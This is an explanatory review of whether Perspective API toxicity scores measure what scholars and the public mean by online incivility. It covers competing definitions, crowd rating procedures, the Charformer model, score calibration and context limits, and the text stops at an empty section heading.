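# Do toxicity classifiers such as Perspective API measure what people mean by online incivility?

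## What incivility means and what toxicity classifiers detect

Incivility is speech that breaks norms of respect in discussion. Researchers in political science, psychology and communication study how common it is online, who produces it and how it affects readers. A large platform carries more posts than any team can read, so many researchers use a toxicity classifier, a program trained on human judgements to score how likely a reader is to find a text rude. They most often use Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, will close on 31 December 2026. Researchers get a toxicity score for each post, average the scores over a person or a year, and report the average as a level of incivility.

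Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) provide a clear example of this practice in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*. They collected 1,293,753 original tweets by members of the US Congress from 2009 to 2019 and used Perspective's toxicity score, on a scale of 0 to 100, to measure each tweet's incivility. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5, which they reported as a 23% increase in incivility. They defined incivility narrowly, as impolite language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful.

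Other researchers use other names for the same kind of score. Kim, Guess and colleagues, in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, use "toxicity" and "incivility" interchangeably. Motte, who also scored the tweets of Congress, calls the result "offensive communication". Törnberg (2025), studying 18 million messages by parliamentarians in 17 countries, uses only "toxicity" but cites the finding on incivility in Congress as part of the same literature. Whether these terms can be used interchangeably depends on what incivility is, and scholars have disagreed about that for at least twenty years.

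### Scholarly definitions

Most of them accept that incivility violates social norms. They part ways over which norms count.

In *Democracy online*, Papacharissi (2004) distinguishes civility, which is respect for the collective traditions of democracy, from politeness, which is a matter of manners. She therefore rejects etiquette as the standard for civility, since a heated or even rude argument can be civil. She also argues that strict etiquette does harm by making people reserved and steering them towards safe topics. The Engaging News Project quotes her definition of incivility as "behaviors that threaten democracy, deny people their personal freedoms, and stereotype social groups". She applied her distinction between civility and politeness to 287 discussion threads in political newsgroups and judged most of the messages civil.

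Papacharissi also objected to how earlier research on Congress had measured incivility, by counting name-calling, vulgarity, synonyms for "lie" and similar items. She argued that a definition based on vocabulary does not last, because words that once counted as name-calling become acceptable. The same concern applies to any classifier that learns from the judgements of one period and then scores posts from another.

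Most content analysts nevertheless went the way she advised against, for the practical reason that coders can see words. Kevin Coe, Kate Kenski and Stephen Rains, in a 2014 article on comments at a newspaper's website, defined incivility as features of discussion that convey "an unnecessarily disrespectful tone" towards the forum, its participants or its topics. They had their coders look for five forms:

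- name-calling, i.e. disparaging words aimed at a person or group;
- aspersion, i.e. disparaging words aimed at an idea, plan, policy or behaviour;
- lying, which here means accusing someone of dishonesty, not telling a lie;
- vulgarity;
- pejorative for speech, i.e. a disparaging remark about how somebody communicates ("stop whining").

By the account of Kim and colleagues, about one comment in five contained incivility under this scheme.

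Muddiman (2017), in *Personal and Public Levels of Political Incivility*, tried to keep both traditions. Personal-level incivility breaks the norms of politeness, for example by shouting, swearing or insulting people. Public-level incivility breaks the norms of political process, for example by refusing to compromise, spreading misinformation or taking secret money. Muddiman coded 279 news texts about four American political conflicts and found a personal-level violation in 82% of them and a public-level violation in 72%. Because the events were contentious, these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary conversation, but they suggest that a measure of rudeness could leave out a lot of political incivility.

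Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* defines incivility differently, as a matter of tone. On her account, an uncivil comment would become civil if the vulgar word or name-calling were removed, and its substance would not change. She uses "intolerance" for speech whose substance denies people equal standing or rights, even when it is politely worded, such as the view that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. She also had empirical grounds for the distinction. In comments on news websites and on a news organisation's Facebook page, incivility was associated with justified opinions and disagreement, while intolerance tended to appear in like-minded threads where nobody contested it.

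Rossini and Papacharissi agree about what endangers democracy, but they use the word "incivility" in nearly opposite ways. Papacharissi treats the polite denial of a group's rights as the model case of incivility, while Rossini doesn't count it as incivility at all. Readers told that "incivility rose by a fifth" therefore need to know which definition the researcher used.

### What ordinary people call uncivil

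One way to resolve the dispute is to ask the public. Muddiman ran two experiments in which Americans read one-sentence descriptions of political conduct and rated each from 1 (extremely civil) to 5 (extremely uncivil).

| | Participants | Personal-level | Public-level | Civil conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 experiment | 258 | 3.88 | 3.42 | 1.68 |
| 2015 experiment | 1,024 | 3.64 | 3.37 | 1.95 |

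People rated both kinds of violation above the midpoint of 3, and rated personal-level violations as more uncivil. The difference was moderate in 2013 (0.63 standard deviations) and about half that in the larger sample (0.31).

People separate the two kinds of incivility less firmly than the theory implies. In the larger sample, a statistical model with a single incivility factor fitted the ratings almost as well as one with two. Muddiman had also classed phoney campaign advertisements as a public-level violation, but participants rated them much as they rated insults and shouting. People seem to see dishonesty as something close to rudeness. Participants judged descriptions of what politicians and broadcasters had done, rather than the words they used, which limits how far these findings apply to scoring posts.

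Kenski, Coe and Rains surveyed people about online comments, using the five forms of incivility in the 2014 scheme. They concluded that the public does not divide incivility into the dimensions that scholars focus on. But according to Rossini's summary of their research, people do see name-calling and vulgarity as highly uncivil, though not aspersion or a pejorative tone. People agree most about even harsher speech. In a 2016 survey of students by Stryker, Conway and Danielson, over 80% called slurs and threats of harm very uncivil, while fewer than 40% said the same of interruptions and attacks on character.

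Vargiu, Nai and Garzia, in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, go further and argue that whether speech is uncivil depends entirely on who is judging it and in what situation. In February 2024 they showed 1,884 Americans fictional candidates who insulted or ridiculed their opponents, and varied who the candidate was, what the attack concerned and how nasty the campaign had been. The attacks averaged 56 on an incivility scale of 0 to 100, so people found open insults and mockery only moderately uncivil. The same attacks were rated about 4 points higher when they came from a candidate who prized strength over empathy, and 3.6 points higher in a campaign already full of abuse. Both effects ran against the researchers' predictions. Compared with attacks by a candidate of unknown party, those by a candidate from the respondent's own party were rated 2.7 points less uncivil, and those by a candidate from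 the opposing party 3.9 points more.

These shifts are real, but small beside the spread of the ratings, whose standard deviation was 23 points. They do not show that incivility is whatever anyone likes to call it. What they do establish is that some of the judgement rests on facts about the speaker and the occasion, and a program that receives only the text of a post has no access to those. (Disagreement between groups of readers raises further problems for comparisons.)

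Overall, this evidence is more favorable to the classifiers than the theoretical literature is, because the forms of incivility that people most readily recognize, such as slurs, threats, name-calling and vulgarity, are visible in the wording.

### What Jigsaw means by toxicity

According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, publishers can use Perspective's scores to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments and let readers filter what they see. Jigsaw did not build the tool for social science. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

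That definition differs from the scholarly ones in two ways. It includes a predicted effect on an audience, whereas the scholarly definitions refer to a norm. It is also about keeping a conversation going, which the owner of a comment section wants but Papacharissi thought was a poor guide to democratic value.

The original purpose also affects how much error a user can tolerate. A moderator with a thousand comments to check needs the worst ones ranked near the top. If a harmless joke is ranked there too, the moderator reads it and lets it through. When a researcher averages a million scores, nobody reviews each comment, so every scoring error goes into the average.

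Besides toxicity, Perspective scores narrower qualities, which it calls attributes: severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit. In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020) chose attributes to stand for forms of incivility, using the one for obscene language to represent profane language, insult for name-calling, threat for threats, and the one for identity-based hate for negative stereotypes. Two of the four authors were at Jigsaw. The team acknowledged that the available algorithms limited their definition of incivility. The table below shows the effect of that limit by adding the forms for which they had no matching attribute. Its right-hand column gives what one would expect from the descriptions of the attributes.

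| Form of incivility or intolerance | Attribute that could catch it | Likely trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgarity | Profanity, sometimes sexually explicit | Friendly swearing counts too |
| Name-calling | Insult | Sarcastic praise contains no insulting word |
| Threat | Threat | Veiled threats |
| Slurs and stereotypes | Identity attack | Stereotypes in neutral wording |
| Aspersion on a plan or policy | None | Insult may respond if the words also demean a person |
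| Accusation of lying | None | "Liar" may register as an insult; "she knows that figure is false" may not |
| Pejorative for speech | None | Insult may respond to the harsher cases |
| Polite exclusion of a group | None | Identity attack looks for hatred, which the wording lacks |
| Refusal to compromise, misinformation | None | The offence lies in conduct or fact, not in wording |

"None" means that no attribute targets the form. The general toxicity score sometimes rises anyway, because Perspective responds to more than a list of bad words. Frimer and colleagues include, among their examples of high incivility, a 2009 tweet in which Senator Arlen Specter accuses a rival of having the worst attendance record of Pennsylvania's representatives. It contains no swear word or insulting name, but it scored 45.1. A tweet that attacks the Green New Deal on its price scored 6.4.

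The four examples of high incivility all score between 45 and 49. Frimer and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that an observer would find the text rude or disrespectful. On that interpretation, the scores predict that slightly fewer than half of observers would object to each example. A researcher who counted only texts scoring above 50 would exclude all four.

The evidence of a gap is strongest for intolerance. Bruns (2024), in *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers*, reports a conference talk in which Rossini compared automated scores with human labels on more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets about immigration. Profanity and insults received the highest toxicity scores, but discrimination, hostility and character assassination did not score high. Bruns's account is a short summary that omits the scores, so it supports the direction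 of the result but not its size. *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility* also supports this result. It tested leading classifiers on 13,000 American political tweets that crowd workers had labeled as impolite in style or intolerant in substance, and found that detecting these categories often requires a high-level understanding of meaning and social context.

Kim and colleagues, who used Perspective, state that their findings concern disrespectful tone and word choice, and may not extend to intolerance expressed without profanity or sexist or xenophobic terms. That fairly describes what Perspective detects, but readers would not learn it from the word "incivility" in a headline.

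### Three posts

Three invented posts show how far the definitions diverge. In the first, a friend writes, "Holy shit, Maria, what a speech." In the second, a stranger replies to a politician, "Another triumph from our great economist. Do tell us when you finish school." In the third, someone writes, "With respect, I don't think naturalised citizens should have the vote."

| | Friendly swear word | Sarcastic slight | Courteous denial of rights |
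|---|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi | Impolite at most | Impolite | Uncivil |
| Coe, Kenski and Rains | Vulgarity, so uncivil | Name-calling, if the coder hears the sarcasm | None of the five forms |
| Muddiman | Personal-level, if anything | Personal-level | Public-level, arguably |
| Rossini | Uncivil in tone, if anything | Uncivil in tone | Intolerant |
| Jigsaw's definition of toxicity | Not toxic; nobody would leave | Toxic, if it would drive people off | Toxic, if it would drive naturalised readers off |
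| Nearest attribute | Profanity | Insult | Identity attack |

The swear word is the easiest to detect and the least objectionable. Anyone who counts profanity will count it, even though the post presumably pleased Maria. Coders using the 2014 scheme face a smaller version of the same problem, since the post contains a vulgar word but its tone isn't disrespectful.

The slight is a compliment that nobody could mean. Vargiu and colleagues used similar ridicule in their experiment, such as mock admiration for opponents as "superior thinkers", and regarded it as milder than open insult. Readers have to know that the compliment is false to recognise the slight. The remark about finishing school helps them do so, but each word of it is harmless on its own.

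A naturalised citizen who reads the last post might well decide that this is no place to talk, which would make the post toxic by Jigsaw's own definition. Yet its wording is calm, and the attribute descriptions give little reason to expect a high score. This gap between Jigsaw's definition and what its models detect exists whichever scholarly definition of incivility a researcher uses.

Experiments can test whether readers themselves react to the calm wording or to the message. Rossini and Vaccari (2025), in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*, set out a design for Brazil, Germany, the UK and the US that varies tone and message independently. Each message contains discrimination, hateful speech or violent threats against women or LGBT people, in either a civil or an uncivil tone.

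### Terms for judging a measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. No single formula establishes it, so researchers argue for it from the concept's definition, the measure's content and how the scores behave. The same toxicity score could have decent construct validity for incivility as Rossini defines it but poor validity for incivility as Papacharissi defines it.

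Convergent validity, the agreement between two different methods of measuring the same thing, is one part of that case. Researchers often express it as a correlation, written r, which is the covariance of two sets of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect straight line). Frimer and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of incivility and found r = 0.627. The square of r is the share of variation that the two sets have in common, here about 39%. That is substantial agreement for a judgement of this kind, but the two can still differ considerably on a given tweet. A correlation also ignores level, so a classifier that gave every post exactly half the human rating would still reach r = 1.

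Often the researcher wants a yes or no for each post. Then the comparison with human labels yields two rates:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are uncivil: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
- Recall is the share of uncivil posts that the classifier flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).

It is easy to raise precision at the expense of recall, or the reverse, so researchers often report their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). F1 is low whenever either one is low.

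*Patterns of Incivility on U.S. Congress Members' Social Media Accounts* (2022) describes a classifier that the researchers trained on comments people had labelled for categories such as name-calling, aspersion and vulgarity. On 2,000 hand-labelled posts and comments, it had a precision of 0.749, a recall of 0.600 and an F1 of 0.667. For every 100 uncivil texts in the test set, it found 60 and wrongly flagged about 20 civil ones. An older classifier that they ran for comparison had a higher precision, 0.835, but a recall of 0.251, so it missed about three in four uncivil texts. On newspaper comments studied by Coe, Kenski and Rains, the new classifier's F1 was only 0.500. Those comments were older and came from a different kind of site, but the result suggests that training a classifier on scholars' own categories does not make those categories easy to detect.

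All of this assumes that the human labels are correct, so it matters how well human coders agree. Raw percentages overstate their agreement when one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

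For example, in a preliminary step of Hopp and colleagues' study, two coders marked whether each of 100 messages was political. They disagreed on one, so raw agreement was 99%, but kappa was 0.80. These figures are consistent with one coder marking two messages as political and the other marking the same two and one more. Chance agreement would then be (0.02 × 0.03) + (0.98 × 0.97), or about 0.95, which leaves only 0.05 for agreement beyond chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, applies a similar correction and can handle more than two coders.

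Correcting for chance agreement matters for incivility because uncivil posts are usually a minority. If 5% of the posts in a sample are uncivil, a classifier that labels every post civil will match the human coders' labels 95% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

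## How a text gets its attribute scores

Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels, and researchers also use human labels to test them. Perspective's score for a post predicts how people would rate it, so the meaning of the score depends largely on the rating task.

Someone on a news site wrote, "haha you guys are a bunch of losers." The comment is now in Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million comments that Jigsaw paid people to rate. In Hugging Face's *toxicy probability*, a copy of some of this data, the comment's toxicity label is 0.893617, which is the fraction you get if 42 of 47 raters call a comment toxic.

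### The rating task

In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed the rating task from interviews and Jigsaw's documents. Jigsaw recruited workers through Crowdflower, a marketplace for small paid jobs, tested them on comments with known answers, and had at least ten of them rate each comment. The workers received a definition of toxicity and eight examples, and they saw each comment without the conversation around it.

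Workers rated the comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The two middle options were apparently "toxic" and "hard to say", the wording that *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses in a similar task for language models. Workers also answered yes or no to each of five narrower questions: whether the comment was profane or obscene, sexually explicit, an attack on someone's identity, insulting, or threatening.

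Two bodies of rated comments are public. The older one comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, asked raters about personal attacks rather than toxicity, but they describe their method in more detail than Jigsaw has for its later models. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, which gave a classifier little to learn from. They therefore added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had written around the time of the block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. This raised the share of attacks in the labelled data to 11.7%, about 13 times their share of ordinary talk-page comments. Agreement among raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

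Civil Comments is the larger collection. According to TensorFlow, the Google machine-learning library that distributes the data, the comments appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and raters saw each comment without the one it replied to. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 people usually rated each comment, with far more for some, and that there were almost 9,000 raters in total.

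### From votes to a prediction

If seven of ten raters call a comment an attack, labelling by majority view gives it a 1. Wulczyn and colleagues instead tried labelling such a comment 0.7, reasoning that a comment everyone finds offensive probably differs from one that 60% of people find offensive.

They trained models both ways and compared them on a measure called AUC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here an attack) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Fractional labels improved the best type of model even at predicting the majority's view, raising its AUC from 0.959 to 0.966. They also raised its rank correlation with the share of raters who saw an attack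 from 0.59 to 0.68.

A model learns to match a fractional label by minimising a penalty called cross-entropy. If y is the label and p is the model's prediction, then for one comment

penalty = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)].

With y = 0.7, the penalty is 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5, 0.61 for 0.7 and 0.76 for 0.9. It is lowest when the prediction equals y, the share of raters who said the comment had the attribute. Training repeats this calculation over many comments and adjusts the model slightly each time to reduce the total penalty.

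Each label is an estimate from a small panel of raters. If 70% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, the standard error of the share among ten of them is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 10), or about 0.14, so a second panel could easily produce 0.6 or 0.8. With three raters, the closest possible share to 0.7 is two out of three, or about 0.67. These errors partly cancel out over a large training set, but they limit how closely any model can match the label of a single comment. Small panels can still be informative about disagreement. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had 1,983 of Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments rated again and found that five ratings per post captured the meaningful patterns.

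### The 2022 model

Perspective's early models represented each word as a list of numbers learned from large collections of text, and passed these to a neural network. Misspellings were a problem for such models, as were languages for which Jigsaw had no separate model. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a replacement that handles many languages with one model. It is a Charformer, a type of neural network that reads bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary. It works as follows:

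1. The model converts each byte of the text into a vector, i.e. a list of numbers.
2. At each position it forms candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and gives each block a score for how useful it is there.
3. It turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted sum of the blocks. In symbols, the result at position i is Σ P(b,i) × X(b,i), where X is the block of size b and P is its weight. In effect, the model learns for itself where to divide a text.
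4. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence.
5. A stack of transformer layers, the design behind modern language models, relates each part of the text to the others.
6. A final layer produces a number between 0 and 1.

Someone who types "l0ser" to evade a filter changes only one byte, and the rest of the word still looks familiar to the model.

Jigsaw trained the model in two stages. The model first learned to restore missing stretches of text, using web pages in many languages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments from Perspective's users and partners. It then learned to score toxicity from 38 million records, mostly in English, drawn from texts that clients had sent to Perspective for scoring without opting out of storage. Jigsaw had some of them translated and had people label them for toxicity.

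The table shows AUC for the larger of the model's two versions, which has 268 million parameters, and for the Perspective models it was meant to replace.

| Test material | Earlier Perspective | New model |
|---|---|---|
| English comments from live traffic | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| Russian comments from live traffic | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| Mixed-language comments from live traffic | 0.716 | 0.902 |
| Public multilingual challenge | 0.877 (without Turkish) | 0.937 |
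| Covertly toxic comments | not reported | 0.607 |

The new model improved mainly on texts that mix languages and on languages that Perspective had not served before. It made almost no difference for English, where a comparison model that Jigsaw built on its own comment data did slightly better (0.982). Performance also varied by language, with a low of 0.819 for Indonesian.

The last row matters most for incivility. Covert toxicity includes microaggressions, which are slights that contain no openly hostile words. Even after extra training on such comments, the model ranked a covertly toxic comment above a harmless one only about 61% of the time. It could easily miss text like the sarcastic compliment to the "great economist" in the previous section.

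The high figures also call for some caution because the test labels for live traffic came from the same kind of rating as the training labels. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that such agreement shows how closely a model follows Jigsaw's rating scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. Lees and colleagues also report results only for toxicity, so their paper does not show how well the new model scores insults or threats.

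It is often unclear which model produced a published score. When Jigsaw launched its new Charformer model in December 2021, it used the model for ten added languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish stayed on older models at first. *Digital Guardians* (2025), which scored comments from German newspapers, describes Perspective as a Charformer and cites Lees and colleagues, but the launch they reported did not include German. Frimer and colleagues probably also used an older model for their 2022 study of Congress.

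Lees and colleagues don't report how many people rated each of the 38 million records, or whether the labels were fractions or majority votes. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw retrained its models without letting users choose a fixed version, and did not announce every change.

### What each attribute covers

Jigsaw defines each attribute in a single sentence. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the company for not explaining how the attributes differ, how they relate to toxicity as a whole, or whether the list is complete. Readers therefore have to infer part of what raises each score from the definitions and from rated examples. One example, in Hugging Face's *civil comments*, ends with "Who would read a book by a woman." Its labels are consistent with 65 people having rated it.

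| Label | Share of raters | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.83 | 54 |
| Insult | 0.83 | 54 |
| Obscene (Perspective's "profanity") | 0.66 | 43 |
| Identity attack | 0.34 | 22 |
| Severe toxicity | 0.11 | 7 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.06 | 4 |
| Threat | 0.00 | 0 |

The shares add up to far more than 1 because each question was separate. The same holds for Perspective's scores.

*aiXamine* (2025) paraphrases severe toxicity as covering highly offensive, aggressive or hostile comments that are especially likely to drive people away or silence them. Jigsaw derived it from the same four-point scale as toxicity, but trained the model to recognise comments that raters had called "very toxic". In the example, most of the 65 raters found the comment toxic, but only seven put it at the top of the scale. A high toxicity score predicts wide agreement that a text is toxic at all, so even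 a mild insult can score high if raters agree that it is toxic. A high severe toxicity score predicts agreement that the text is extreme. Jigsaw also intended the attribute to react less to friendly swearing. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) uses the toxicity score instead because most severe toxicity scores are close to zero, with a few very high ones.

Jigsaw defines an insult as an "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment towards a person or a group of people". This clearly covers name-calling, such as "bunch of losers", but the word "negative" makes the definition much broader. Harsh criticism of a politician's record could meet it without containing any rude words.

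The identity attack attribute covers "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity". Slurs and open contempt for a group should raise the score most. The example comment dismisses books by women because women wrote them, yet only about a third of the raters marked it as an identity attack. A model that accurately predicts the raters' answers will give such a comment a low score. The model may also score harmless sentences too high when they name a group, which raises separate questions about fairness.

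A text counts as sexually explicit if it "contains references to sexual acts, body parts, or other lewd content", whether or not it is disrespectful. Frank advice about contraception would probably score higher on this attribute than a cutting remark about someone's intelligence, so the attribute alone is a poor indicator of incivility.

Profanity means "swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language". It depends on vocabulary and not on the target.

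The threat attribute is for texts that express an intention to hurt a person or group. The clearest cases state that intention explicitly. In a message such as "I know which school your kids go to", the reader has to infer it.

Toxicity is the main attribute. By the time Rieder and Skop wrote, severe toxicity, insult, identity attack, profanity and threat had reached what Jigsaw calls production status, meaning it considered them tested well enough for practical use. The sexually explicit attribute was still experimental, and Jigsaw discouraged its use in real settings. Perspective API now lists it alongside the others, but *Digital Guardians* reports only the other six attributes for German.

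The service as a whole covers 18 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. Rieder and Skop warn that models for languages other than English may have been trained on less data and could be less accurate.

Perspective also offers eight experimental attributes based on 16 million comments that the *New York Times* shared with Jigsaw, along with its moderators' reasons for rejecting some of them. They include "attack on commenter", "inflammatory", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". These attributes predict the decisions of one newspaper's moderators, so they aren't finer versions of the crowd-rated attributes.

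### A sample response

A researcher's program sends Perspective the text and a list of attributes to score, and Perspective returns a structured text file. The example below follows the format in Google's 2019 specification for the service. The comment is "Good article. You guys are a bunch of losers." and the scores are invented.

```
{
  "attributeScores": {
    "TOXICITY": {
      "summaryScore": { "value": 0.81, "type": "PROBABILITY" },
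      "spanScores": [
        { "begin": 0,  "end": 13,
          "score": { "value": 0.03, "type": "PROBABILITY" } },
        { "begin": 14, "end": 45,
          "score": { "value": 0.88, "type": "PROBABILITY" } }
      ]
    }
  },
  "languages": ["en"]
}
```

The summary score applies to the whole comment. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* directs new users to this score, and it is generally what researchers mean by "the toxicity score". Span scores apply to parts of the text. "Begin" and "end" are character positions counted from zero, so the first span is "Good article." and the second is the insult. Users must request scores for separate parts, and get them only if the model can produce them.

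Span scores could help with a long post that is polite except for one sentence. But the specification has no rule for calculating the summary score from them, so a researcher who averages the span scores (here 0.46) creates a new measure.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Google and Jigsaw have explained the score in at least three ways. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team behind Perspective, described it on its early website as a text's similarity to comments that people had called toxic or likely to make them leave. In a 2019 specification, Google called it a "level of confidence" in the label. In later documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, Jigsaw describes it as the likelihood that a reader would see the attribute in the text. In Jigsaw's example, "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 for toxicity, "indicating that 8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic".

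Many papers repeat this last reading, including *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025). Others change it. *aiXamine* refers to human content moderators instead of readers, and moderators may well judge differently. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a scale from healthy contributions at 0 to "very toxic content" at 1, which makes the score a measure of severity.

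The idea that the scores measure severity is the easiest to reject. Suppose all ten raters find "You are an idiot" toxic but not very toxic, while six of ten find a coded racist remark very toxic and the other four do not recognize it as racist. The labels, which are the shares of raters who found each comment toxic, would be 1.0 and 0.6, so the milder comment would have the higher label. Rieder and Skop also conclude that the scores do not reflect severity.

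A score of 0.8 is ambiguous even when read as a probability. Wulczyn and colleagues explain that a model trained on the fraction of raters who objected to each comment predicts that fraction, whereas a model trained on majority votes predicts how likely it is that most raters would object. If 60% of readers object to a comment, a perfect model of the first kind scores it 0.6, while a perfect model of the second kind scores it close to 1, provided the panel of raters is large.

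A more serious difficulty comes from how Jigsaw adjusts the model's output. According to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite Jigsaw's technical documentation, Jigsaw normalises scores against a set of texts of which half are toxic. Ordinary conversation contains far less toxicity. On their account, the score therefore does not correspond to how severe the toxicity is, how common it is, or how far raters agree.

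Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a score s is exactly right for the evenly split set, in the sense that a share s of the texts with that score are toxic. If the base rate in a researcher's own material is π, and toxic and non-toxic texts each get the same spread of scores as before, then

probability that the text is toxic = πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)].

| Base rate of toxic texts | Probability that a text scoring 0.8 is toxic |
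|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.04 |

The same 0.8 would mean "probably toxic" in a notorious forum and "probably fine" in a gardening group.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a gap of this kind. From 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the 2017 British general election, they chose 1,000 that represented every part of Perspective's scale equally. Five trained annotators labelled these using Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. The scores averaged about 0.5, so if they were accurate probabilities, roughly 500 of the tweets would be toxic. Individual annotators marked between 12 and 103 as toxic. For a tweet scoring about 0.7, the estimated probability that most annotators would consider it toxic was only 0.2.

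The formula gives the same result, 0.2 for a score of 0.7, if one tweet in ten is toxic. The true rate was probably lower, because even a sample weighted towards high-scoring tweets contained so few toxic ones. The normalisation therefore doesn't neatly explain the result. The annotators had also spent weeks labelling hateful content and may have been harder to shock than Jigsaw's crowd workers. Whatever the reason, the "eight out of ten people" interpretation did not hold for those tweets.

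Perspective nevertheless ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899. AUC depends only on order, so a classifier can have a high AUC even if all its probabilities are far too high. Vidgen and colleagues conclude that classifier scores are usually ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates a greater chance of abuse, but a score twice as high does not indicate twice the chance.

They also showed that researchers can correct the probabilities. Fitting a curve from scores to human labels on 80% of the sample cut the average squared error on the rest from 0.25 to 0.06. Jigsaw had made a similar adjustment, but they understood its main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators when the models changed. That helps a newspaper whose software holds back every comment above 0.8, but it doesn't mean that 80% of readers would call a comment with that score toxic.

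### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be both rude, in a broad sense, and likely to drive someone away. According to Rieder and Skop, the raters' instructions instead described a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or keep their views to themselves. Hartmann and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between the definition users read and the labels the model learned from.

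| Comment | Public definition ("and") | Rating instructions ("or") |
|---|---|---|
| Rude, and likely to drive people off | Toxic | Toxic |
| Rude, but nobody would leave | Not toxic | Toxic |
| Polite, but likely to drive people off | Not toxic | Toxic |

In practice, rudeness was probably enough for a worker to label a comment toxic, because someone judging quickly can see that a comment is rude but can only guess whether it would make anyone leave. One could argue that the two versions are closer than they look, since "otherwise" can be read as treating rudeness as one way of driving people off.

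The "or" version may well be better for researchers who study incivility, because scholars define incivility by norms, and an insult breaks a norm even if everyone stays in the discussion. People often do stay. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. If raters had applied the public definition strictly, they would have had to label much of the abuse that keeps people engaged as non-toxic.

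The instructions also allowed raters to mark a polite denial of rights as toxic, because it might silence the people concerned. Only 22 of 65 raters saw an identity attack in the remark about women, which gives little reason to think that many marked polite denials as toxic.

### Missing context and long texts

Perspective scores each text by itself, as the raters did. "You must be very proud" is a compliment below a graduation photo and an insult below a report of a fraud conviction, but it gets the same score in both places. Google's 2019 specification includes an optional field for the article or earlier messages to which a comment responds, but Rieder and Skop found that Perspective classified single texts without context. A model trained on labels from people who saw only the comment has had little chance to learn what difference context makes. Jigsaw later released 9,969 comments whose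 raters could read the preceding comment, far fewer than the two million in Civil Comments.

Hartmann and colleagues, citing work by Talas and Hutchings, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and that the published documentation did not mention this limit. That is roughly 85 words of English. A 280-character tweet fits, but many newspaper comments and forum posts do not, so an insult in the last line of a long post would not affect its score.

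The figure is close to the 512 bytes that Lees and colleagues set as the maximum length in the first stage of training. If the two limits are connected, the cut-off would come after far fewer characters in some languages. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, most Arabic letters take two, and Hindi and Chinese characters usually take three, so 512 bytes hold only about 170 Chinese characters. A researcher can get around the limit by splitting a long post into pieces and scoring each one, but must then decide how to combine the scores.

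## How text scores are summarised for a person, a feed or a platform

Perspective scores one text at a time, but most research questions are about people, feeds or platforms. Researchers therefore have to summarise hundreds or millions of attribute scores in a few numbers. They choose which texts to include, which attributes to use and how to combine the scores, and different choices can reverse a ranking even when the underlying scores are the same.

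### Which texts to include

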